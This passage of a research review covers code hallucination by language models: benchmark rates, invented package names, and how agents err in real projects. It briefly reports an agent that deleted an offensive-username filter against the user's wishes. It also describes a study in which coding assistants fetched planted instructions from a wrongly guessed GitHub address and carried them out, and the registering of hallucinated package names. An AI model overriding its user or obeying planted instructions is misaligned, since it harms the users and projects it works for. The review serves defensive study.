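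The fourth label is strict, since code that uses `dotenv` would probably do what the user needs. A repair tool that replaces an invented name with the nearest real one would get the same label. The label makes more sense when the substitute does something different, because the user gets working code for the wrong task with no hint that anything changed.

### What the 17 models did

The models gave 6,137 replies. On the 270 requests, 54 per cent of the replies were hallucinations, or ungrounded code. Another 31 per cent were refusals, and 15 per cent were sound answers, such as code with the misspelled name corrected. Most of those probably belong to the third family, where many requests have a good solution. Without that family, the hallucination rate would be between 61 and 62 per cent.

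| Model | Year | Hallucinated (%) | Refused (%) | Hallucinated on controls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 428B | 2026 | 23 | 60 | 9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 2026 | 27 | 60 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 29 | 54 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 2024 | 37 | 48 | 1 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 2026 | 40 | 45 | 2 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 2025 | 46 | 36 | 1 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 2025 | 46 | 39 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 230B | 2026 | 51 | 31 | 1 |
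| DeepSeek-V3.2 671B | 2025 | 53 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 2025 | 56 | 29 | 0 |
| Devstral-Small-2 24B | 2025 | 58 | 25 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 2023 | 66 | 20 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 2025 | 68 | 14 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 2024 | 69 | 18 | 4 |
| DeepCoder 14B | 2025 | 74 | 13 | 9 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 2024 | 84 | 5 | 12 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 2023 | 90 | 3 | 16 |

Only one of the 1,547 replies to the controls was a wrongful refusal, so the models that refused most often were not simply cautious about everything. That count excludes prompts that got no answer. MiniMax-M3, which reasons at length before it answers, used up its limit of 16,384 tokens without answering 28 of the 361 prompts, including 8 controls. The benchmark usually counts these failures as hallucinations, which probably explains most of the model's 9 per cent hallucination rate on the controls. When the researchers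 raised the limit to 131,072 tokens, the model finished 23 of the 28 replies.

The controls may also be too easy to reveal over-refusal. If the real packages in them are mostly well known, a model that rejected every unfamiliar name could do well on this benchmark but annoy users by refusing genuine packages that are new or obscure.

Safety rules can cause a different kind of wrongful refusal, in which an agent treats a harmless command as forbidden. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a filter for offensive usernames, against the user's wishes, because the filter triggered its safeguards.

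### Size helps more with theorems than with names

Dasu and colleagues grouped the models by size and compared their hallucination rates, in per cent.

| Size group | Models | Theoretical impossibilities | Nonexistent entities | Of these, npm packages and Rust crates | Typos, transplants, open tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 4 | 84 | 88 | 100 | 34 |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49 | 71 | 90 | 10 |
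| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32 | 61 | 85 | 13 |

Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities and somewhat better on nonexistent entities. A model can learn from textbooks in its training data many theorems about what programs cannot do, but no textbook lists the packages that nobody has published. The model therefore has the same difficulty that Delulu's judges had with imports, because an unfamiliar name may still be real.

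However, size may not be the main cause. The small models date from 2023 and 2024 and the large ones from 2025 and 2026, so the large models also benefited from newer training methods. The researchers also ran every model with up to 32 billion parameters at reduced numerical precision, which can lower performance.

Larger models do not always hallucinate less than smaller ones in the same family. Qwen2.5-Coder's hallucination rate was 69 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version and 37 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter version. Both versions date from the same year and ran at the same precision. The two gpt-oss models had the same overall rate. On theoretical impossibilities, the larger model's rate was 26 per cent and the smaller model's was 30 per cent. On nonexistent entities, the rates were 80 and 79 per cent. The two models may be more alike than their names suggest, since the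 larger uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token and the smaller 3.6 billion.

Only MiniMax-M3 did much better on nonexistent entities, with a hallucination rate of 31 per cent. Even so, it hallucinated on half of the npm and Rust requests. When asked about `@secure-io/sanitize`, an invented package for cleaning up web content, it attributed it to Microsoft, which gives a developer who believes the claim less reason to look the package up.

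The rates also vary between languages. Across all models, they were 94 per cent for npm packages, 87 per cent for Rust crates, 76 per cent for C headers, 63 per cent for both Go and Python modules, and 33 per cent for Java. Each category has only 6 to 20 requests, so the choice of names may explain part of the variation.

### Warnings that do not stop the code

Of the hallucinations, 66 per cent were confident fabrications (roughly 36 per cent of all replies to the 270 requests), which gave the user complete code and no warning. Another 19 per cent were hedged compliance (roughly 10 per cent of all replies), and 13 per cent were task substitution (roughly 7 per cent). Counting refusals, about 41 per cent of all replies contained some warning. These figures are rough, because the judge and the human labeller agreed on the behaviour in only 67 per cent of the hallucinations they both identified.

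Hedging was more common in better models. It made up 4 per cent of the hallucinations by CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, and 29 per cent of those by the three models that hallucinated least. The correlation across all 17 models is weak, though, and could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to detect a problem before they learn to act on it. If so, a coding tool could hold back code whenever the model's reply expresses doubt that the task is possible.

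Similar replies occur in real conversations. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes users who asked for a web scraper, a program that extracts data from a website, when the model could not see the site. The model sometimes invented names for page elements and added that the real names would depend on the site. Other users asked for a chart and got a Python script to draw one. One of them objected and asked for the chart itself, but users can only object like this when the substitution is easy to see.

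### Working code with a false description

Forty-seven per cent of the hallucinations use something that does not exist, so a registry lookup, an import check or a compiler could catch many of them. Another 43 per cent use only real libraries and functions but have a false comment, name or accompanying explanation. Tests and registry lookups would usually miss these.

Take the request for an exact count of distinct values in a fixed amount of memory. A model might answer with this C++ code:

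```cpp
// Counts distinct values using constant memory
std::unordered_set<int> seen;
for (int v : stream) seen.insert(v);
return seen.size();
```

The code compiles and returns the right count, so a unit test passes. It uses only the standard library, so it contains no invented name to look up. But the set stores every new value, so its memory use grows with the number of distinct values.

No other program could do better. Suppose there are n possible values, and two streams contain different sets of them, A and B. If A and B differ in size, the program must give different counts. If they are the same size, some value x is in A but not in B, and adding x to both streams must leave the first count unchanged and raise the second by one. Either way, the program's memory must differ after the two streams. There are 2ⁿ possible sets, so the program needs 2ⁿ different memory states, which takes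 at least n bits.

A developer could expose the false comment by measuring memory use on a large stream, but they would have to suspect the problem first. Other claims are harder to test. One request is for a Java module that guarantees agreement between computers even if one crashes and messages can take arbitrarily long. A known theorem rules this out for deterministic programs, but the failure may appear only under a particular pattern of delays that no test produces.

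False descriptions make up 80 per cent of the hallucinations on theoretical impossibilities and 18 per cent of those on nonexistent entities. In false descriptions of nonexistent entities, the model writes ordinary working code and attaches the invented name to it. The judge assigned these labels by reading the replies, and a human check confirmed 29 of the 30 checked.

### How the wording changes the answer

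Dasu and colleagues presented each request in one of ten wordings. The hallucination rate was 64 per cent when the user wanted an example for internal documentation and 63 per cent when the user was modernising a service. It was 44 per cent for a "quick question" and 43 per cent when the user was learning the language. Requests that mentioned a deadline had a rate of 52 per cent, and those that mentioned a tech lead had a rate of 56 per cent. The researchers conclude that models comply more readily when a task sounds like routine work that someone has already approved.

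The gap between documentation requests and the two kinds of question is 21 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 8 to 34. The effect of wording alone could be smaller. Each request had only one wording, so the 23 documentation requests may have been harder. The ranking of the wordings stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the type of request, but difficulty also varies within a type. Comparing the extremes of ten groups also tends to exaggerate a difference. Testing every request in all ten wordings would show how much of the gap is due to wording.

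Wording also affects how often models invent academic references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that models hallucinated 74.1 per cent of references when asked for "recent and influential" work and 55.0 per cent when asked for "seminal and foundational" work. All ten models showed the same pattern. This effect is different, though, because the two prompts call for different references, and older, famous works appear more often in training data.

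Differences between requests explain 34 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15 per cent for differences between models. On 33 of the requests, at least 16 of the 17 models hallucinated, and on 10 requests none did. Raj and Sahu also found that models tend to fail on the same requests. When they passed Llama-3.1-8B's failures to the larger Llama-3.3-70B, it failed on 71 of 85. They attribute this to the models' shared training, although their detector may have wrongly flagged some of the repeated failures.

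### Invented and misspelled names

In Dasu and colleagues' test, misspelled package names caused far fewer hallucinations than invented ones (14 per cent compared with 94 per cent for npm packages). The researchers conclude that models catch requests that look suspicious. But a reply counts as correct if it uses the right spelling, and a model may write the usual name without detecting the typo. The paper also cites Twist and colleagues, who found that misspellings can trigger fabricated imports.

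Raj and Sahu report a much lower rate for invented names. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten prompts that named fake Python packages, and it used only one of the names, `ultrarag`, as given. In three cases it chose a similar name, such as `fastyaml` for `fastyamlparser`. In the other six it used real packages, such as `pdfplumber`, and Raj and Sahu count these as refusals.

Dasu and colleagues would count a replacement as a refusal only if the model told the user that the requested package did not exist. Under that rule, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate could be anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent. The model also may not have rejected the names consistently, because Raj and Sahu elsewhere list `pdfgenius`, one of the six, among the names that both their models produced.

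### Closed models

All 17 models in Dasu and colleagues' study have open weights, and there is no comparable result for closed models such as Claude and GPT. The nearest evidence comes from BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsensical questions by Peter Gostev. According to Steel.dev, which publishes benchmark leaderboards, 40 of the questions are about software, and some of the 100 involve plausible frameworks that do not exist.

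Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports that the rate at which models clearly rejected a nonsensical question ranged from 2 to 91 per cent across 88 model configurations from early 2026 or before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91 per cent, the open-weight Qwen 3.5 scored 78, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 48, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, but its lead is too large to be explained by its own vote. Some closed models would therefore probably do much better than DeepSeek V3.2 on impossible coding requests, though rejecting a nonsensical question is a different skill from knowing which packages exist.

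More reasoning did not reliably help on BullshitBench, and in several model families it made the results worse. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive. Dasu and colleagues' results on reasoning are mixed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, hallucinated far more often than the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, but MiniMax-M3 reasoned the longest and hallucinated the least.

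### Getting a model to decline

Telling a model that it may decline is apparently not enough to make it do so. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) told code models to answer only if they were more than 95 per cent confident and otherwise to write "I don't know", which carried no penalty, but the models still tended to write code. In one case, OpenCoder had to check whether a number is a difference of two squares, but its program checked for a sum of two squares. The number 3, for example, is a difference of two squares (4 − 1) but not a sum of two squares.

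That task was solvable, so the only reason the model should have declined it was that it was likely to fail. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) defines abstention this way and recommends refusing a task when the model's hallucination score on it exceeds a threshold. A model that could perfectly predict its own failures would also decline impossible requests, but it might not be able to tell the user whether the task was impossible or just too hard for it.

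*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes a related problem, in which coding agents edit code even when a request needs no change. It notes that existing benchmarks mainly reward resolving issues, not leaving sound code alone.

Another option is to ask about the package separately. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025), the model must answer yes or no when asked whether a package of that exact name exists in the registry. A further prompt then tells it to rewrite the code using only the packages provided. This might help when the model expresses doubt but writes the code anyway. It is less likely to help when the model expresses no doubt, because its answer still comes from memory.

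The models Dasu and colleagues tested also had to answer in a single attempt, without tools. An assistant that can query npm could find out that `dotenv-vault-lite` does not exist before writing any code. To recognize that the exact count in fixed memory is impossible, it would need to know the theorem or work out the proof.

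## What the scores say about AI-written software

Benchmarks test models on prepared items, so the results may not hold for software that people use. Package names are a good way to check this, because a public registry shows whether a name exists and researchers can track what happens to an invented one.

### How often models invent packages

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, reports the largest measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist. The researchers gave 16 models, all from 2024 or earlier, questions about Python and JavaScript. Half the questions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The models wrote 576,000 code samples and named 2.23 million packages,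 of which 19.7 per cent did not exist. The rate was 5.2 per cent for the GPT models and 21.7 per cent for open models such as CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral.

Many of the invented names recurred. The researchers took 500 Python prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times, using GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama-7B and DeepSeek-6.7B. The same name came back all ten times in 43 per cent of cases and never in 39 per cent. A developer can therefore catch many invented names by repeating the prompt, but those that keep coming back will look real. The 43 per cent applies only to names that have already appeared once. The share among all the names a model might invent is probably lower, because a name that the model always gives is more likely to appear that first time.

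Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. The table shows the percentage of package mentions that were invented and the percentage of all answers that included an invented package.

| Model | All mentions | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 |
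| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate of invented packages per answer partly because it declined, or gave no usable code, in 31.5 per cent of cases. Among its usable answers, the rate is about 3.1 per cent. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 2.75 per cent, a developer who made 50 unrelated requests of this kind in a working week would have about a 75 per cent chance (1 − 0.9725⁵⁰) of receiving at least one invented package.

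The type of question affects the rate of invented packages about as much as the choice of model does. Across the five models, 2.3 to 3.1 per cent of package mentions were invented on the Stack Overflow questions, compared with 4.8 to 5.4 per cent on the model-written ones. The model-written questions may exaggerate the problem, because each was based on a particular package, which makes the model being tested more likely to name one.

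Churilov's figures come from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They replace a range of 4.62 to 6.10 per cent in earlier versions, which used outdated lists of package names and counted some correct import statements as hallucinations. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their hallucination rates.

The two studies are hard to compare because they collected package names differently. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking each model which packages its code or the task required, whereas Churilov took only names that appeared in the answers. This difference in method alone could account for a gap of a percentage point or two between the GPT models of 2024 and the models of 2026. DeepSeek V3.2 has a far lower rate than the 2024 average for open models, but it is also a much larger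 model than any of them.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. These are only 4.6 per cent of the 2,282 different invented names in Churilov's data, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42 per cent. More than half of the 104 are one character away from the name of a registered package. Asking a second model for the same code would often produce the same wrong name, which is a reason to check names against a package registry instead.

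### Invented names outside the laboratory

In October 2025, someone added 47 skills, which are instruction files for coding agents, to a public GitHub project. A language model had written them, according to Eriksen's post *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* on the blog of the security company Aikido. At least two of the files included instructions to run `react-codeshift`, an npm package that did not exist. Its name blends the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

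By January 2026, the name was in 237 repositories (project folders on GitHub). Most were direct copies of the original, and none was a major project. Eriksen then registered the name with an empty package before an attacker could. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to automatic copying and security scans, and between one and four on each of the next five days. He takes the later downloads as proof that agents were following the instructions. That is plausible, since downloads of an unused package normally drop to zero, but people running the command by hand would also produce downloads. He reports no harm to anyone. skills.sh's *react-modernization* (2026), a security audit of a skill with the same name as one of the two, describes commands that use the real `jscodeshift`, so someone had apparently corrected the skill by March.

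The command would have failed for anyone who tried it before Eriksen registered the name. The error still lasted three months because people copied the files without running or checking them.

However, references to missing packages in public code do not always come from models. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the documentation of MikroORM, a database library, and finding an instruction to run a package that nobody had published. Treating every unregistered package name on GitHub as a hallucination would therefore overcount hallucinations.

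People have deliberately registered hallucinated package names since 2024. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that several models kept inventing. The package had 30,000 downloads in three months. Some downloads were probably automatic, but the total is far above the few dozen that Eriksen considers normal for a package nobody uses.

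Churilov's data allow a rough test of whether attackers watch for such names. His list of names shared by all five models became public by accident on 30 April 2026. About six months later, someone had registered 1 of the 104 names on the list (1.0 per cent) and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names (1.1 per cent). Publication had no visible effect, but the list was too short for the study to reliably detect a rise to less than about 10 per cent. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware before his tests, and the registries had since removed it.

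The same weakness affects GitHub projects as well as packages. To copy a project from GitHub, a program needs both the project's name and its owner's account name, but users often give only the project's name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) reported that six models from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families filled in the wrong owner in 0.9 per cent of queries about five famous projects from 2013 to 2018, but in 92.4 per cent of queries about ten popular projects from 2025. An attacker who controls one of the wrong addresses could place harmful instructions where a coding agent will read them.

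The researchers registered one such address and tested this danger under controlled conditions. Six coding assistants, including Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, fetched the planted material and carried out its instructions in 20 to 65 per cent of trials, depending on the assistant and the test. Most models gave the same wrong owner for the project used in the tests, so the rates would probably be lower for many other projects. Spira and colleagues informed the affected companies before publication.

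### Which faults reveal themselves

An invented package normally makes the installation fail, so the person or agent installing it finds out at once, but other faults go unnoticed unless someone looks for them.

| Fault | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package name | The installation fails, unless someone has registered the name | The installation itself |
| Invented module, method or parameter | In Python, the program stops when it reaches the line | A run that reaches the line |
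| Real but wrong package or project | It installs, and may run | Checking what it does and who published it |
| Wrong logic | The program gives a wrong result | A test that checks this result |
| False claim about the code | The program works but lacks a promised property | Someone who checks the claim |

Registration moves an invented package from the first row to the third, as happened to `react-codeshift` when Eriksen claimed the name.

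Faults of the third kind may be nearly as common as those of the first. Spira and colleagues ran Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, 500 times on the ten recent projects, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. It gave an unregistered address in 26 per cent of runs and the address of a real project that the user had not asked for in about 21 per cent. It gave the right address in only 10.6 per cent and no usable address in the rest. An unregistered address fails until someone registers it, whereas the address of the wrong project already works, and a lookup would confirm that the project exists.

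The last two kinds are also common. Logical errors made up most of the incorrect code in Voronkova and colleagues' study, and many of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues collected were working code with a false description. Delulu contains neither, so a high score on it provides evidence about the first two rows of the table but little about the other three.

### Where the tests differ from practice

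Most of the detection benchmarks show the model a single file or function, but working software consists of many files that refer to each other. Delulu leaves out files that depend on the rest of their project, so it excludes the kind of error that Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in the work of coding agents in *StateMirror*. In one of their examples, an agent imported `env` from a module that offers only `Env`. In another, it confused the order of two folders and tried to import `textual.src`. Judging either line requires seeing the rest of the project. Some tests, such as SWE-bench, use whole projects, but Erfanian and colleagues note that these reveal hallucinations only incidentally.

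Python also dominates the evidence. HalluCode and CodeMirage contain only Python, and *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* describes the early studies of invented packages as focused on Python and JavaScript. Results in other languages can be much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports these percentages of invented packages for two older DeepSeek models.

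| Model | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.3 billion parameters | 35.6 | 30.0 | 40.8 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek, 6.7 billion parameters | 12.6 | 10.2 | 24.4 | 44.8 |

The larger model did far better in Python but only slightly better in Rust, so a good result in Python doesn't reliably predict the rate in other languages. The ranking of languages also differs between studies. In Spracklen and colleagues' study, the models invented more packages in JavaScript than in Python, while all five models in Churilov's study invented more in Python.

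The HalluCode and CodeMirage results also describe older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small open models), which developers have largely replaced. Newer judges do much better than older ones on Delulu, but the rate of invented packages has not clearly fallen. GPT-4 Turbo's rate in 2024 was 3.59 per cent, almost the same as that of the best model in Churilov's test. Old results may therefore be badly out of date for recognition but still roughly right for package names.

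New models also have to write code with libraries that appeared after their training. Spira and colleagues' comparison of old and recent projects shows how large an effect this can have. In Spracklen and colleagues' study, all 16 models invented more Python packages for topics that had become popular within the past year. A benchmark made from established libraries will miss this effect. Such a benchmark also becomes easier over time, as more material about its libraries enters the training data.

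The largest difference between benchmarks and practice may be that benchmarks usually take the model's first answer, while a coding agent can run commands and search the web. Spira and colleagues measured the effect of searching in Cursor CLI, a command-line coding assistant, with Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agent chose the right project in 93.4 per cent of the 939 runs in which it searched before copying one, but was wrong in 99.1 per cent of the 442 runs in which it did not search first. The researchers did not assign searches at random, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it, and a model has no other way to learn who owns a project newer than its training data.

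Small changes in wording affected how often the agent searched. When told to clone (copy) a project, Gemini and GPT searched in at least 94 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. When asked to print a command for cloning the same project, Claude searched in 80 per cent of runs, Gemini in 10 per cent and GPT in none. Giving a model a search tool therefore does not guarantee that it will check a name, and a score from one prompt may not hold for another.

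### What agents do in real projects

Shan and colleagues provide some of the evidence closest to field data. They examined 4,398 public records of SWE-agent, a program that lets a model work on a software project, as it tried to resolve issues from real Python projects. They count a tool call as hallucinated if it relies on something missing from the working environment. This definition is broader than the others in use because it covers wrong file paths, badly formed editor commands and real packages that aren't installed.

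By that definition, 43.9 per cent of the runs contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 46.6 per cent in runs that failed to resolve the issue and 32.3 per cent in runs that succeeded. About four-fifths of the runs failed, so the overall rate would be lower for an agent that usually succeeds. Calls that relied on a missing Python module, package or name, the category closest to hallucinated code, occurred in 1,017 runs, or 23 per cent.

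Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 of these errors from the first failed command. In about 70 per cent of cases, the agent later ran a corrected version, after a median of three steps. In the other 30.3 per cent, it never retried the command and continued for a median of 18 more steps before failing the task. It is unclear how often the hallucination caused that failure, because an agent that is already struggling with a task may make more false assumptions.

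Finished work is a better guide to what reaches users. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collected 932,791 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by five coding agents, including OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 of them. Agents imported libraries in 29.5 per cent of these but added a dependency, meaning a package new to the project, in only 1.3 per cent.

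That leaves few chances for an agent to name an invented package. The 1.3 per cent comes to about 350 pull requests. If one in twenty of these named a package that does not exist, the whole sample would contain only about 17 such pull requests. The one-in-twenty figure comes from Churilov's single-answer rates, and it may be too high for agents that try to install a package before they submit their work. Models choose packages much more often when asked to write code from scratch, as in the package studies, than when making routine changes to an existing project.

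These studies do not measure how much hallucinated code agents submit. Twist and Zhang counted imports and dependencies but did not check whether the code used them correctly. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) checks the packages that agents add or update against a database of known security flaws, which would not reveal an invented method or a false comment. A pull request also omits whatever the agent tried and discarded, so it cannot show how often the agent hallucinated while working.

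### Will tools and agents catch most hallucinations?

There is good evidence that references to missing names and files can be detected and corrected. Shan and colleagues built a checker that reads each command before the agent runs it and tests whether the files, modules and names in it exist. On 2,508 labelled actions, its precision was 0.940 and its F1 was 0.817, which implies a recall of about 0.72. The best language model they tried as a judge had an F1 of about 0.60 and took a median of 17.73 seconds per check, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for the checker. When the checker reported a problem, agents corrected at least 95 per cent of the faulty calls. However, the researchers found their test cases through error messages, so these figures apply to faults that would have produced an error anyway.

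In a trial on 79 tasks, catching those faults earlier with the checker cut running time by 15.8 per cent and the amount of text the model processed by 11.8 per cent, while the share of solved tasks held steady. This suggests that hallucinated calls mostly slowed the agents down, and that other mistakes determined whether they solved the task.

Some agents also check reliably without such help. In Cursor CLI, Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors in 155 runs that named a recent project. With a sample of that size, its true error rate could still be close to 2 per cent.

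On a pessimistic reading, a model reviewing code will miss the same errors that a model writing it makes. If a model invents a package in 4 per cent of its mentions and a reviewer independently misses a tenth of the inventions, 0.4 per cent get through. If the reviewer mistakes the same invented packages for real ones, up to 4 per cent could get through. Delulu gives some support to this reading because imports were hard both to write and to judge, but this does not show that the models failed on the same items. Churilov's 104 shared names are stronger evidence because they show overlap in individual names.

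Spracklen and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2024 by asking models whether given names were valid Python packages. GPT-4 Turbo had a precision and recall of 0.89 on names from its own answers and 0.91 on names from other models. GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher on its own names, with 0.82 on both measures compared with 0.78. Only CodeLlama did clearly worse on its own names, with a recall of 0.60 compared with 0.66, and it tended to call everything valid. So these models could often reject names they had invented, and their own inventions were not much harder for them to detect than those of other models.

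That result weakens the pessimistic reading without refuting it. The names were a random sample, and the errors could be concentrated among the names that a model repeats every time. Researchers could settle the question for package names by mixing the 104 shared names with real packages and testing the five models that invented those names. If the models rejected most of the invented names, a simple follow-up question would be a useful safeguard.

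A registry lookup can catch an invented name even when two models make the same mistake. No equivalent source exists for checking logic or claims, and a second model may accept the same false explanation. Researchers could estimate how many such faults reach users by having people check the names, results and explanations in a random sample of accepted pull requests from AIDev.
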